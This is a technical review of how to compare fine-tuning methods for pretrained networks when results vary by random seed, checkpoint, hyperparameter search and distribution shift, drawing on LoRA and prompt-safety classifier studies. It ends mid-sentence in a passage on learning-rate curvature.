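# Comparing fine-tuning methods for pretrained networks when results vary by random seed and by distribution shift

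## Adaptation methods, distribution shift and random seeds

A pretrained network is a neural network already trained on a large, general dataset, such as web text or captioned photographs. An engineer can adapt it to a task such as sorting satellite images by land use or flagging unsafe requests to a chatbot. The engineer starts from a checkpoint (a saved set of the pretrained weights) and trains it further on a smaller set of labelled examples. Any procedure for doing this is an adaptation method. Several are widely used, and they require very different amounts of resources. Researchers compare them by how accurate the resulting models are on data that resembles the training data and on data that doesn't. Accuracy also depends on chance events during training and on how much effort went into tuning each method, so comparing methods is partly a statistical problem.

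### What each method trains

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, split an adapted network into a feature extractor $g$ with weights $\theta$, which turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer $v$, the head, which turns those numbers into an answer:

$$f(x) = v^\top g_\theta(x)$$

Pretraining supplies the starting weights $\theta_0$. The head is usually new, because the categories of the task are new.

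Full fine-tuning (FT) trains $\theta$ and $v$ together by gradient descent from $\theta_0$, so each task needs its own full-size copy of the network. Linear probing (LP) keeps $\theta$ at $\theta_0$ and trains only the head, which for classification amounts to logistic regression on fixed features. LP-FT first trains the head on frozen features, then fine-tunes all the weights from there. It differs from FT only in the head's starting point. Kumar and colleagues argue that this matters because a random head has to change a lot during training, and the features change along with it, mostly for inputs that resemble the training data.

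LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. For a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA freezes $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$W = W_0 + sBA$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, $s$ is a fixed scaling factor, and the rank $r$ is small. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and $r = 16$, the two factors have 32,768 entries in total, compared with 1,048,576 in the full matrix. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so their product is zero and training begins exactly at the pretrained network. With GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Many other methods also train only a small number of weights, but *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026)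 calls LoRA the most widely adopted.

The name "LoRA" covers a range of procedures, so results for it in different papers may concern noticeably different methods. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers and set $s$ to a constant divided by $r$. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for sorting prompts into safe and unsafe. They adapted every linear layer in the attention and feed-forward blocks and divided the constant by $\sqrt{r}$. With their constant of 64 and rank of 16, $s$ is 16, whereas the original rule would give 4.

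Prompt tuning leaves the pretrained network's weights unchanged. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a few vectors in front of the input text, where word encodings would normally go, and trained only those vectors. For a version of the T5 language model with 11 billion weights, a five-vector prompt has 20,480 trainable numbers.

Weight averaging starts from a finished fine-tuning run. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, took the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$, this time with the head included in both, and used the mixture

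$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and 0.5 as the suggested default. They named the method WiSE-FT. Mixing the weights of two neural networks typically produces a useless one, but along the straight line from a pretrained network to its own fine-tuned version they found that accuracy stays high. The method needs a pretrained model that can already do the task to some degree. Theirs was mainly CLIP, an image model that can classify a picture by matching it to the names of the categories.

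| Method | Trains | Leaves fixed | New weights that start random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FT | All weights | Nothing | Head, if new |
| LP | Head | Feature extractor | Head |
| LP-FT | Head, then all weights | Feature extractor, in the first stage only | Head, in the first stage |
| LoRA | $A$, $B$ and any new head | Pretrained weights | $A$ and any new head |
| Prompt tuning | Prompt vectors | Entire network | Prompt vectors, unless they start from word encodings |
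| Weight averaging | All weights, in the fine-tuning run before the averaging | Nothing | None when the head comes from category names |

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) lists two ways to adapt a model without training any weights: placing worked examples in the prompt, and editing the model's internal activations while it runs. The questions below about training seeds do not apply to these methods.

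### Accuracy in and out of distribution

Suppose the training examples come from some source, which statisticians describe as a probability distribution $P_{\text{id}}$. In-distribution (ID) performance is performance on new examples from that same source. Out-of-distribution (OOD) performance is performance on examples from a different source, $P_{\text{ood}}$. Kumar and colleagues define both as expected losses:

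$$L_{\text{id}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{id}}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big], \qquad L_{\text{ood}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{ood}}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct label for $x$, and $\ell$ measures how bad the model's answer is. If $\ell$ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus that. The expectation cannot be computed exactly, so researchers estimate it from a finite test set, which adds some noise.

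The Functional Map of the World dataset labels each satellite image with one of 62 building or land-use categories, such as "hospital". Kumar and colleagues trained on images from North America and tested on other North American images (ID) and on images from Africa and Europe (OOD). Their fully fine-tuned network scored 56.5% on the ID test and 32.0% on the OOD test. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying such shifts, splits the same images by year as well as by region, so that a model trained on older images is tested on newer ones.

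"Out of distribution" means outside the distribution of the data used for adaptation. The pretraining data may well have included African cities, and the theory of Kumar and colleagues assumes that pretraining gave the network features useful for both sources. Wortsman and colleagues avoid the terms ID and OOD because they also evaluate CLIP before any fine-tuning, when there is no task training data to define the terms against.

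### What a seed controls

A run is one complete training of one method. Training software takes its random choices from a number generator, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. During fine-tuning the seed typically determines:

- the initial weights of a new head;
- LoRA's random factor $A$, or the initial vectors of a randomly started prompt;
- the order in which training examples arrive;
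- which units dropout switches off at each step (dropout is a technique that disables random parts of a network during training to limit overfitting);
- the random crops, flips and similar changes that data augmentation applies to the training examples.

Every run starts from the same pretrained checkpoint, so the spread across fine-tuning seeds doesn't include variation from repeating pretraining. The seed can also affect some methods more than others. Linear probing has a convex training loss, so its starting point should hardly matter once training has converged. A language model that answers in words through its existing output layer needs no new head, so under full fine-tuning the seed affects only data order and any dropout.

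No particular random seed is reliably better than others. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fully fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on 13 tasks with five seeds each, including 42, which is often considered lucky. None of the five stood out across tasks.

Running the same code twice with the same seed often does not give the same model. *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, warns that results can differ between software releases, between machines, and between processors and graphics cards, even with identical seeds. Part of the reason is that computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, in 32-bit precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then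 adding 1 gives 1. A graphics card adds thousands of partial sums in parallel, and for some operations the order depends on which finishes first, which the seed does not control.

Training can magnify such tiny differences. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image network twice with the same random choices, but changed one weight by the smallest step that 32-bit numbers allow. After three passes through the data, the two copies had 41.3% and 30.9% accuracy. Both ended near 90%, but over repeated runs this one-bit change produced roughly as much spread in final accuracy as changing the entire initialisation. Those networks were trained from scratch, and a short fine-tuning run from a good checkpoint may be less sensitive to small changes. Alderete and colleagues retrained one fully fine-tuned model at the same seed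 and got identical outputs on every test item. They still describe their training as not exactly reproducible at a fixed seed, and expect a rerun to reproduce the distribution of scores but not each score. PyTorch has a deterministic mode that removes much of the problem but often makes training somewhat slower.

### Five scores

Take five invented runs of one method, identical except for the seed, with accuracies of 81.4, 82.8, 83.2, 83.6 and 84.0%. Their mean is 83.0. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far single runs typically fall from the mean:

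$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

The deviations are −1.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, their squares add up to 4.0, and dividing by 4 and taking the root gives an SD of 1.0 point. Because the runs differ only in their seed, this is the seed SD. (Some papers divide by $n$, which gives 0.9 here. Zhou and colleagues do so, and label the result "variance" although their formula includes the square root.)

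The standard error describes the uncertainty of the mean. It equals the standard deviation (SD) divided by the square root of the number of observations, as Habibzadeh (2025) explains for medical authors in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*. Five runs with an SD of 1.0 have a standard error of $1.0/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45. With twenty runs and the same SD, the standard error would be 0.22.

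If someone repeated the whole five-run experiment many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean, here the average over all the seeds one might have used. Habibzadeh's rule of thumb is the mean plus or minus two standard errors, which suits his example of blood-sugar readings from 36 people. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the SD, so the multiplier has to be larger than two. For five scores it is 2.78, according to the $t$-distribution table from the US standards institute, NIST (2015). If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the interval is 83.0 ± 1.2, or 81.8 to 84.2.

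"83.0 ± 1.0", "83.0 ± 0.45" and "83.0 ± 1.2" can all describe the same five runs, so a reader needs to know which quantity follows the ± sign.

### The trouble with one number per method

Many published tables have no such sign at all. *LARGO* (2025) proposes a new adaptation method and compares it with older ones on answering questions about images. It gives these accuracies for four of the older methods, with the OOD column averaging five shifted test sets:

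| Method | ID accuracy (%) | Mean OOD accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probing | 43.72 | 24.48 |
| LoRA | 64.87 | 40.84 |
| LP-FT | 64.15 | 40.43 |
| Weight averaging | 64.25 | 40.18 |

Linear probing trails by about 20 points on the ID test, a gap that seed noise is unlikely to explain. The other three methods are within a point of one another, and LP-FT and weight averaging swap places between the columns. *LARGO* nonetheless interprets the small deficits of LP-FT and weight averaging as a sign that such blends miss new visual patterns. If the seed SD were half a point, the difference between two single runs would have an SD of about 0.7 points, as large as LoRA's ID lead over LP-FT. The table gives no way to check the actual seed SD. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out that this kind of inference tacitly assumes that training the same recipe again would give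 the same score.

That assumption can fail badly. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry trained with a memory-saving form of LoRA. With seed 42, the error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew. For one of the increases in size, the interval for the change in error excluded zero, but that interval accounted only for the choice of test items. With new seeds, the average scores for the different training set sizes differed by no more than the equivalent of one test item.

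Hyperparameter tuning can also change how methods rank. Alderete and colleagues found that full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.1 points on one model when each method used a conventional learning rate (the size of the training steps), but LoRA was ahead by 0.4 points when the same search chose both rates. Papers rarely report how much searching was done for each row of a results table, and the rows may come from different laboratories. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) takes the figures for most of its competing methods from two earlier papers.

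The choice of test data also affects which method scores higher. On the satellite images, full fine-tuning beat linear probing by 7 points in North America, but linear probing was almost 5 points ahead in Africa and Europe, where the fine-tuned runs also differed more from seed to seed. Someone who chose a method for mapping Africa from the North American results alone would have picked the worse one.

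## Stating the claim and choosing what to vary between runs

"Linear probing beats full fine-tuning on satellite images of Africa" can mean several things. It may compare two trained networks, for someone who needs to pick one. It may mean that linear probing usually works better when starting from a particular checkpoint. Or it may be about the methods in general, including with other checkpoints, training images and tasks. Ten runs of each method can be plenty to support one of these claims and nearly useless for another, depending on what changed between runs.

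### What each claim generalises over

Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, similarly sorts comparisons into those between finished predictors, between learning algorithms on one task, and between learning algorithms across tasks. Williams borrows the distinction between fixed and random factors from experimental design. A fixed factor takes the specific values that the experimenter cares about, such as LoRA and LP-FT. A random factor takes values that represent a larger set, as five seeds represent all the seeds one might have used. A random factor has to change between runs, because otherwise one can't tell from the results how much they depend on it.

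| Claim | What has to vary | What can stay fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This trained model beats that one | Test examples | Both sets of weights |
| This method is better on average from this checkpoint | Fine-tuning seed, test examples | Checkpoint, training set, task |
| This method is better across checkpoints, training samples and tasks | All of the above, plus checkpoints, training samples and tasks | Only what the claim names as fixed |

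Comparing two models that are already trained does not require retraining. Both models classify the same test examples, and the uncertainty comes from the finite number of examples. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that only the test data can be varied when a model is bought through an API (an online connection). The result is weak evidence about the methods behind the two models, since another seed could have produced a different model from each method.

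Keeping the checkpoint fixed is often the right choice, because many engineers start from the same released weights and care about the average over fine-tuning seeds from those weights. The result then applies only to that checkpoint, and omitting that limit from the write-up is a mistake. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish the artifact, one set of pretrained weights, from the procedure that produced it. They pretrained BERT, a language model from 2018, 25 times with different seeds so that others could test claims about the procedure. On most tasks the original BERT fell within the range of the 25, but it beat them all on one task and did worse than they did on a question-answering benchmark. Small differences in the training setup may be part of the reason, but neither discrepancy could have been detected using the original checkpoint alone.

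Claims about tasks in general are the hardest to support because their sample size is the number of tasks. According to Bouthillier and colleagues, machine learning papers typically use three to five datasets. Running twenty seeds on each of three datasets gives precise estimates of performance on those datasets but very little evidence about performance on any other.

### A typical run or the best of several

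"Better" needs a definition too. The average over seeds describes a typical run, but many published scores come from the best of several runs.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fully fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 2,100 times across four language tasks, changing only the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training data. On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, earlier papers had reported about 70% accuracy for the same model and procedure, but the best of 625 runs reached 77.3%. On a paraphrase task, the best run scored 91.4, above the published scores of three newer models (89.2 to 90.9). These were validation scores, and the researchers used the same scores to choose the best runs. RTE has only 277 validation examples, so some of the gain was probably luck with those examples,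 which would not carry over to new ones.

Dodge and colleagues plotted the expected score of the best of $k$ runs against $k$, and the expected score was still rising after hundreds of runs. Suppose a method's scores are normally distributed across seeds, with mean 83.0 and SD 1.0. The best of five runs averages 84.2, and the best of twenty averages 84.9. Best-of-$k$ scores also favour methods whose results vary more across seeds. A method with mean 82.5 and SD 1.5 is worse on a typical run than one with mean 83.0 and SD 0.5, but its best of ten runs averages 84.8, compared with 83.8 for the other method.

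A best-of-$k$ claim is legitimate if the user will train $k$ models and keep the one with the best validation score. $k$ is then part of the method, so both methods should get the same $k$, and the selected models need a test set that was not used to select them.

Dodge and colleagues also reported that some initial weights did well on every task, but the evidence that these weights are really better is weak. One draw came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. It would make sense to build a draw into the method if it really were that good everywhere. However, their significance tests compared the best and worst of 15 or 25 seeds, chosen after the results were in, and such a comparison tends to show a difference even when the seeds are equally good. After correction for the number of possible pairs, two of the eight tests remain below the usual 5% threshold, and only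 one of them concerns initial weights.

Reporting one lucky run is still a problem in work on image generators. Researchers usually score these with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same generator 25 times and scored ten batches of images from each network. The 250 scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. The networks' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.44, while batches from a single network had a standard deviation of about 0.14. Researchers commonly report error bars over batches from one network. Averaging ten batches reduces the 0.14 to about 0.04 but leaves the 0.44 unchanged.

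For the largest generator, the best of about 20 seeds needed 1 million training steps to reach the score that the worst reached after 2 million. Comparing only those two runs could suggest a twofold speed-up when only the seed had changed. The ranking of seeds also depended on the scoring procedure. When Dufour and colleagues tuned a setting of the image sampler separately for each case, 8 of the 25 seeds moved at least five places. They trained their networks from scratch, with one family of generators and one dataset, so the effect sizes may not apply to fine-tuning.

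### Where the variation comes from

Five sources of variation matter for most comparisons of adaptation methods. Bouthillier and colleagues measured four of them on five tasks. Three of these tasks start from a pretrained network, two using BERT for language and one segmenting images. For each source within training, they did 200 runs, changing only that source. To vary the data, they drew a new training set with replacement from the available examples and tested on the examples left out, so each draw changed both the training sample and the test sample.

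| Source | What changes | Size of its effect in Bouthillier and colleagues' tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining seed | The checkpoint | Not measured |
| Fine-tuning seed | Initial weights, data order and other random choices in training | Initial weights: generally under half the variance from redrawing the data. Data order: similar |
| Training sample | Which labelled examples the method learns from | Largest source, measured jointly with the test sample |
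| Hyperparameter search | The settings that the search returns | On average about as much variance as initial weights |
| Test sample | Which examples the score comes from | Probably most of the joint data effect |

The last row rests on a simple formula. If a model has accuracy $p$ and makes its errors independently, its score on $n$ test examples has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

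The binomial standard error of test accuracy is 2.8 points at 70% accuracy on 277 examples, and 0.3 points at 90% on 10,000. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this error came close to the spread they saw when they redrew the data. This suggests that the finite test set was the main source of the spread in their tasks. The separate effect of the training sample is still unclear, though it should be larger when there are few training examples.

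The variances in the table can't simply be added. In the FID study, three sources measured one at a time would give a combined SD of 0.50 if they were independent, but varying all three together gave 0.44.

Rounding differences between parallel computations also make runs differ, though their importance seems to vary. Tiny numerical changes had a large effect on Summers and Dinneen's small image network, but a much smaller one in the FID study. Dufour and colleagues retrained their generator 24 times with every seed fixed. The networks' weights typically differed by 5 to 6%, but the FID scores had an SD of only 0.05.

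Repeating runs while holding a large source of variation fixed soon stops improving the estimate, because all the runs share the same lucky or unlucky choice. Bouthillier and colleagues compared low-compute ways of repeating runs with an ideal procedure that changes everything each time, including the hyperparameter search. When they changed only the initial weights, 100 runs gave an estimate no better than two ideal runs would, even on the task where this approach worked best. Changing everything except the search worked much better, with 100 runs matching between 2 and 100 ideal runs, depending on the task. Those 100 runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 for 100 ideal runs. It is therefore worth varying whatever takes little compute to vary, even when the claim is only about the average.

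### The pretraining seed

Repeating pretraining takes a lot of compute. Sellam and colleagues used about 1,728 hours of specialised chip time to pretrain each of their 25 BERT models, and pretraining a current large model takes far more.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, avoided most of the computation by building a small artificial world. Their six-layer network learned from text strings giving facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never saw the cities' coordinates. They pretrained it 278 times, changing only the initial weights and the data order. Then they fully fine-tuned each network on a new task: giving the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. Each fine-tuning question used four cities from the Americas or four from the rest of the world, while the OOD questions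 mixed the two groups.

The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but OOD accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, with chance at 0.06. In-distribution accuracy was a poor guide to OOD accuracy. Its median was 0.89, and many networks that failed on the mixed questions still scored high. Pretraining loss was also little help in picking a good checkpoint. Of the 27 networks with the lowest loss, two were among the 15 best on the OOD questions, and a random pick of 27 would contain one or two of those 15.

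To separate the pretraining seed from the fine-tuning seed, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the checkpoints with 14 data orders each. The pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in OOD accuracy. They had chosen those seven to include very good and very bad checkpoints, which inflates the figure. With 43 randomly chosen checkpoints and ten fine-tuning seeds each, the pretraining seed explained 73.6%. In that sample, the standard deviation was 3.6 percentage points between checkpoints and 2.1 between fine-tuning seeds.

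These percentages may not carry over to real models, because the network is tiny and the task is artificial. The OOD questions require the network to have placed both groups of cities on one shared map, which may be unusually sensitive to chance in pretraining. Each accuracy is also the highest of several scores measured during fine-tuning. Yang and Park tested real language models, using ten public versions of Pythia at each of two sizes. After fine-tuning, accuracy on questions that require combining two facts ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger. These ranges come from one fine-tuning seed per checkpoint, so they include fine-tuning noise. They make it plausible that the pretraining seed matters a good deal for some OOD tests, but they don't show how often.

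### Dividing runs between checkpoints and seeds

Suppose that a run's score is an overall mean plus a checkpoint effect with standard deviation $a$ and a fine-tuning effect with standard deviation $b$, all independent. With $P$ checkpoints and $F$ fine-tuning seeds for each, the average contains $P$ checkpoint effects and $PF$ fine-tuning effects. Its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a^2}{P} + \frac{b^2}{PF}}$$

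Take $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, in percentage points, and a budget of ten fine-tuning runs:

| Checkpoints ($P$) | Seeds per checkpoint ($F$) | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 3.02 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 |

With a single checkpoint, extra seeds can't bring the standard error for a claim about checkpoints in general below 3. The usual calculation from those ten scores would give $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, which is right for a claim about this checkpoint but almost ten times too small for the general claim. The formula leaves out test-set noise, which doesn't shrink with more runs if every run uses the same test set.

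Estimating $a$ requires several checkpoints from the same pretraining recipe, such as the 25 BERTs or the ten Pythias, no matter how many runs start from each. Three popular models from three companies are a different kind of sample, because they differ in data, size and design as well as seed. If only one checkpoint exists, it is sensible to limit the claim to that checkpoint.

### When methods share checkpoints

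The table above concerns the average score of one method. A comparison is about a difference, and a checkpoint that helps both methods equally has no effect on the difference. The relevant $a$ is then the standard deviation, across checkpoints, of method A's advantage over method B. If the checkpoint effects for the two methods have standard deviations $a_A$ and $a_B$ and correlation $r$, then

$$a_{\text{diff}}^2 = a_A^2 + a_B^2 - 2r\,a_A a_B$$

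With $a_A = a_B = 3$ and $r = 0.9$, $a_{\text{diff}}$ is 1.34. The fine-tuning effects are still independent, so their variances add up to 2 if $b = 1$ for both methods. Five shared checkpoints, with two seeds per method on each, give a standard error of 0.75 for the difference. Five separate checkpoints for each method would give 1.95 with the same number of fine-tuning runs. Sellam and colleagues therefore recommend a paired design whenever both methods can start from the same checkpoints.

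The variation that remains after pairing reflects how much better some checkpoints suit one method than the other. The correlation of 0.9 is invented, and real values could be much lower. In Yang and Park's larger Pythia model, the checkpoint that scored highest when they penalised changes to the network's internal representations got 0.48. Under plain full fine-tuning, the same checkpoint got 0.30, at the bottom of the range for the ten checkpoints. Noise may account for part of that gap, but comparing the two methods on this checkpoint alone could have been badly misleading.

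Linear probes may also be less sensitive to the pretraining seed than fully fine-tuned networks. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) found in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that the accuracy of linear probes on BERT depended only weakly on the pretraining seed. When they fully fine-tuned ten checkpoints of a smaller BERT with ten seeds each, accuracy on two out-of-distribution tests varied noticeably. But they tested the probes on in-distribution data, so the contrast may be due as much to the type of test as to the method.

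### Small error bars on linear probes, and seeds that pick the data

Linear probing barely depends on its training seed because its training loss is convex. Ten runs on the same 500 labelled images might give an accuracy of 75.30 ± 0.02%, where the ± 0.02 correctly describes the variation between seeds. Training on another 500 images would produce a different output layer, perhaps with 74% or 77% accuracy, and the ± 0.02 doesn't include that variation.

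This can distort a comparison with full fine-tuning. Neither method's interval includes variation from the choice of training sample, but the one for full fine-tuning includes noticeable seed noise, so linear probing looks more thoroughly measured. If the claim is meant to hold for other training sets of the same size, the remedy is to draw several training samples, train both methods on each, and look at the differences between their results. Samples from one limited pool usually overlap, and Williams warns that ordinary tests then need adjusting because they assume independent training sets.

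In few-shot work, where a method learns from a handful of examples per category, "seed" often means the number used to pick those examples. It may also set the initial prompt vectors and the data order. A standard deviation "over three seeds" can therefore include variation from the choice of training examples, whereas in a paper with one large, fixed training set it includes only variation from the random choices made during training.

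*FVG-PT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains on 16 images per category. It adds to an existing prompt-tuning method, PromptSRC, and raises that method's average score over 11 datasets from 77.24 to 77.89. To judge a gain of 0.65 points, a reader needs to know whether the runs behind an error bar used the same images or different ones. Giving each source of randomness its own seed, as Dodge and colleagues did for initial weights and data order, makes this clear and lets researchers measure each source's effect separately.

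## Tuning every method with the same search

Hyperparameters are settings that an engineer chooses before training, such as the learning rate or LoRA's rank. Model selection means choosing these settings, and when to stop training, using validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training and the final test. Luck in the search adds noise to a comparison, but unequal searches are worse because they bias it toward one method, and extra runs don't average out that bias. If one method has a well-chosen learning rate and the other has a rate copied from an older paper, running each with a hundred seeds will make the estimated difference more precise but won't remove the unfair advantage.

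### The procedure

1. List the settings to search for each method and fix a range for each setting before seeing any results. The ranges can differ, since a learning rate that suits LoRA may be far too high for full fine-tuning.
2. Give every method the same budget, meaning the same number of configurations and the same number of seeds per configuration.
3. Score the configurations on validation data and pick the one with the best mean.
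4. If the winner lies at the edge of its range, extend the range and search again, because the score may still be rising there. Give the other methods the same number of extra trials.
5. Train each method's chosen configuration with new seeds and score those runs on the test set.

The new seeds matter because the winning configuration's score, like a best-of-$k$ score, tends to be too high, and more so for noisier methods. Suppose six learning rates are equally good, and each gets a score averaged over three runs. The best of the six scores will be about 1.5 points too high if the seed SD is 2 points, but only 0.3 too high if it is 0.4. Separate test data remove the similar bias from luck with particular examples.

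### LoRA and full fine-tuning on prompt safety

In the prompt-safety comparison by Alderete and colleagues, full fine-tuning's lead over LoRA disappeared once they chose both learning rates with the same search. In their main test, they fine-tuned the Ettin encoder, a 400-million-weight language model that reads a whole text at once, on 29,095 prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset. They ran each method with 15 seeds and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and on unsafe prompts, over 1,709 test prompts.

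The conventional learning rates, taken from earlier research, were 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. At these rates, full fine-tuning scored 2.06 points higher than LoRA (90% interval: 1.17 to 2.95). Ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run.

For the search, Alderete and colleagues tried six rates per method with five seeds each and scored them on 1,099 validation prompts:

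| Learning rate, as a multiple of the conventional one | LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/8 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
| 1/4 (selected for both) | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| 1/2 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| 1 | 83.6 | 86.6 |
| 2.5 | 80.5 | 84.8 |
| 5 | 68.0 | 83.2 |

Full fine-tuning did about equally well at any rate from a quarter of the conventional one up to the conventional one itself. LoRA's conventional rate was already too high and lost more than 3 points. Alderete and colleagues then trained both methods again at the selected rates, with 15 seeds each, and scored them on the test prompts:

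| Learning rates | LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) | Full fine-tuning minus LoRA, with 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 82.57 | 84.63 | 2.06 (1.17 to 2.95) |
| Chosen by the same search | 84.45 | 84.07 | −0.37 (−0.75 to 0.00) |

The second interval lies well inside the ±2-point margin set before any of the runs, so the methods count as equivalent under an equivalence test. The first comparison was inconclusive under the same test. The standard deviation of LoRA's results across seeds fell from 1.99 to 0.65 points, so the learning rate caused much of its apparent instability.

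Full fine-tuning scored 0.56 points lower on the test set at its selected learning rate than at its conventional one, although the validation scores had slightly favoured the selected rate. Five seeds and 1,099 prompts can't reliably separate rates whose scores are so close. The 0.56-point drop accounts for about a quarter of the total swing between the two comparisons. Even if full fine-tuning had kept its conventional rate, the tuned LoRA would be only 0.2 points behind.

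An earlier search shows why selection should use validation data. Alderete and colleagues tried five other rates for LoRA alone and scored them on the test prompts. The best beat the conventional rate by 1.34 points, but the team calculated that picking the best of five on the test set would gain about 1.03 points by chance alone.

They searched only the learning rate, and only for the encoder. On a matching decoder, a model that generates text, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by about 2.7 points at the conventional rates. Halving LoRA's rate in one of the decoder setups added 1.67 points, so poor tuning probably explains part of that lead too. Poor tuning also affects another of their findings. Training the LoRA decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised accuracy by 4.00 points and closed the gap with full fine-tuning, but the gain is 2.33 points when the verdict-only model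 uses half the learning rate. They did not retune the model that writes reasons, so the gain with both models well tuned is unknown.

None of this made the trained models reliable on unfamiliar prompts. Alderete and colleagues also tested Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a general model about twenty times larger, by prompting it for a verdict without training it. On the Aegis test prompts it scored 76.8%, below every trained model. On WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic prompts that includes many attempts to trick a safety filter, it scored 77.7%, while the trained models scored 54.5% to 69.6%. The trained models also flagged 27 to 66% of the harmless but harmful-looking requests in OR-Bench, compared with 2 to 3% for the larger model. Results were mixed on ToxicChat, which consists of real user traffic.

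Changing the decision threshold would not have solved the problem for the models with a classification head, because they also ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones less reliably than the larger model did on all three datasets. The cause of the larger model's advantage is unclear, because it may have seen these datasets during pretraining.

All these out-of-distribution scores come from runs at the conventional learning rates. On WildJailbreak the fully fine-tuned encoder scored 69.6% and the LoRA encoder 63.8%, a much larger gap than on the Aegis prompts. After tuning, the methods had equivalent in-distribution accuracy, but it's an open question whether tuning would also close the gap on WildJailbreak.

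Stricter evaluation had moved the result in the other direction a few years earlier. Several papers had reported that methods like LoRA match full fine-tuning. According to Alderete and colleagues, *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that these papers had chosen checkpoints and reported scores on the same data, and had rarely tested for significance. With separate data for selection and 10 to 20 seeds, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. Alderete and colleagues call their tuned result consistent with the low end of that range. Both differences are small but have opposite signs, so the winner may depend on the task or the model.

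### LoRA variants at their own learning rates

Researchers have proposed many modifications of LoRA and often report large gains. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined how 64 such papers tuned their methods. Of these, 46 fixed the learning rate instead of tuning it, and only one considered learning rate, batch size and rank together. Many of the papers that did tune reported only the best result, so readers can't tell whether the search range was wide enough.

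Lee and colleagues then tuned the original LoRA and nine variants themselves (only four of the nine in some experiments), on language models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights. One variant, PiSSA, starts LoRA's two thin matrices from the largest components of the pretrained weights, where the original uses random numbers and zeros. These are some of the accuracies on mathematics problems for Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights, averaged over three runs:

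| Learning rate | LoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 |

At the lowest of these learning rates, PiSSA scores about 50% higher than LoRA, while at the highest, LoRA leads by more than 4 points. Their best scores, shown in the table, differ by 0.2 points. On a smaller model, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of one another.

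The methods need different rates because their losses curve by different amounts. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly $\lambda x^2/2$, where $x$ is the distance from the minimum and $\lambda$ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

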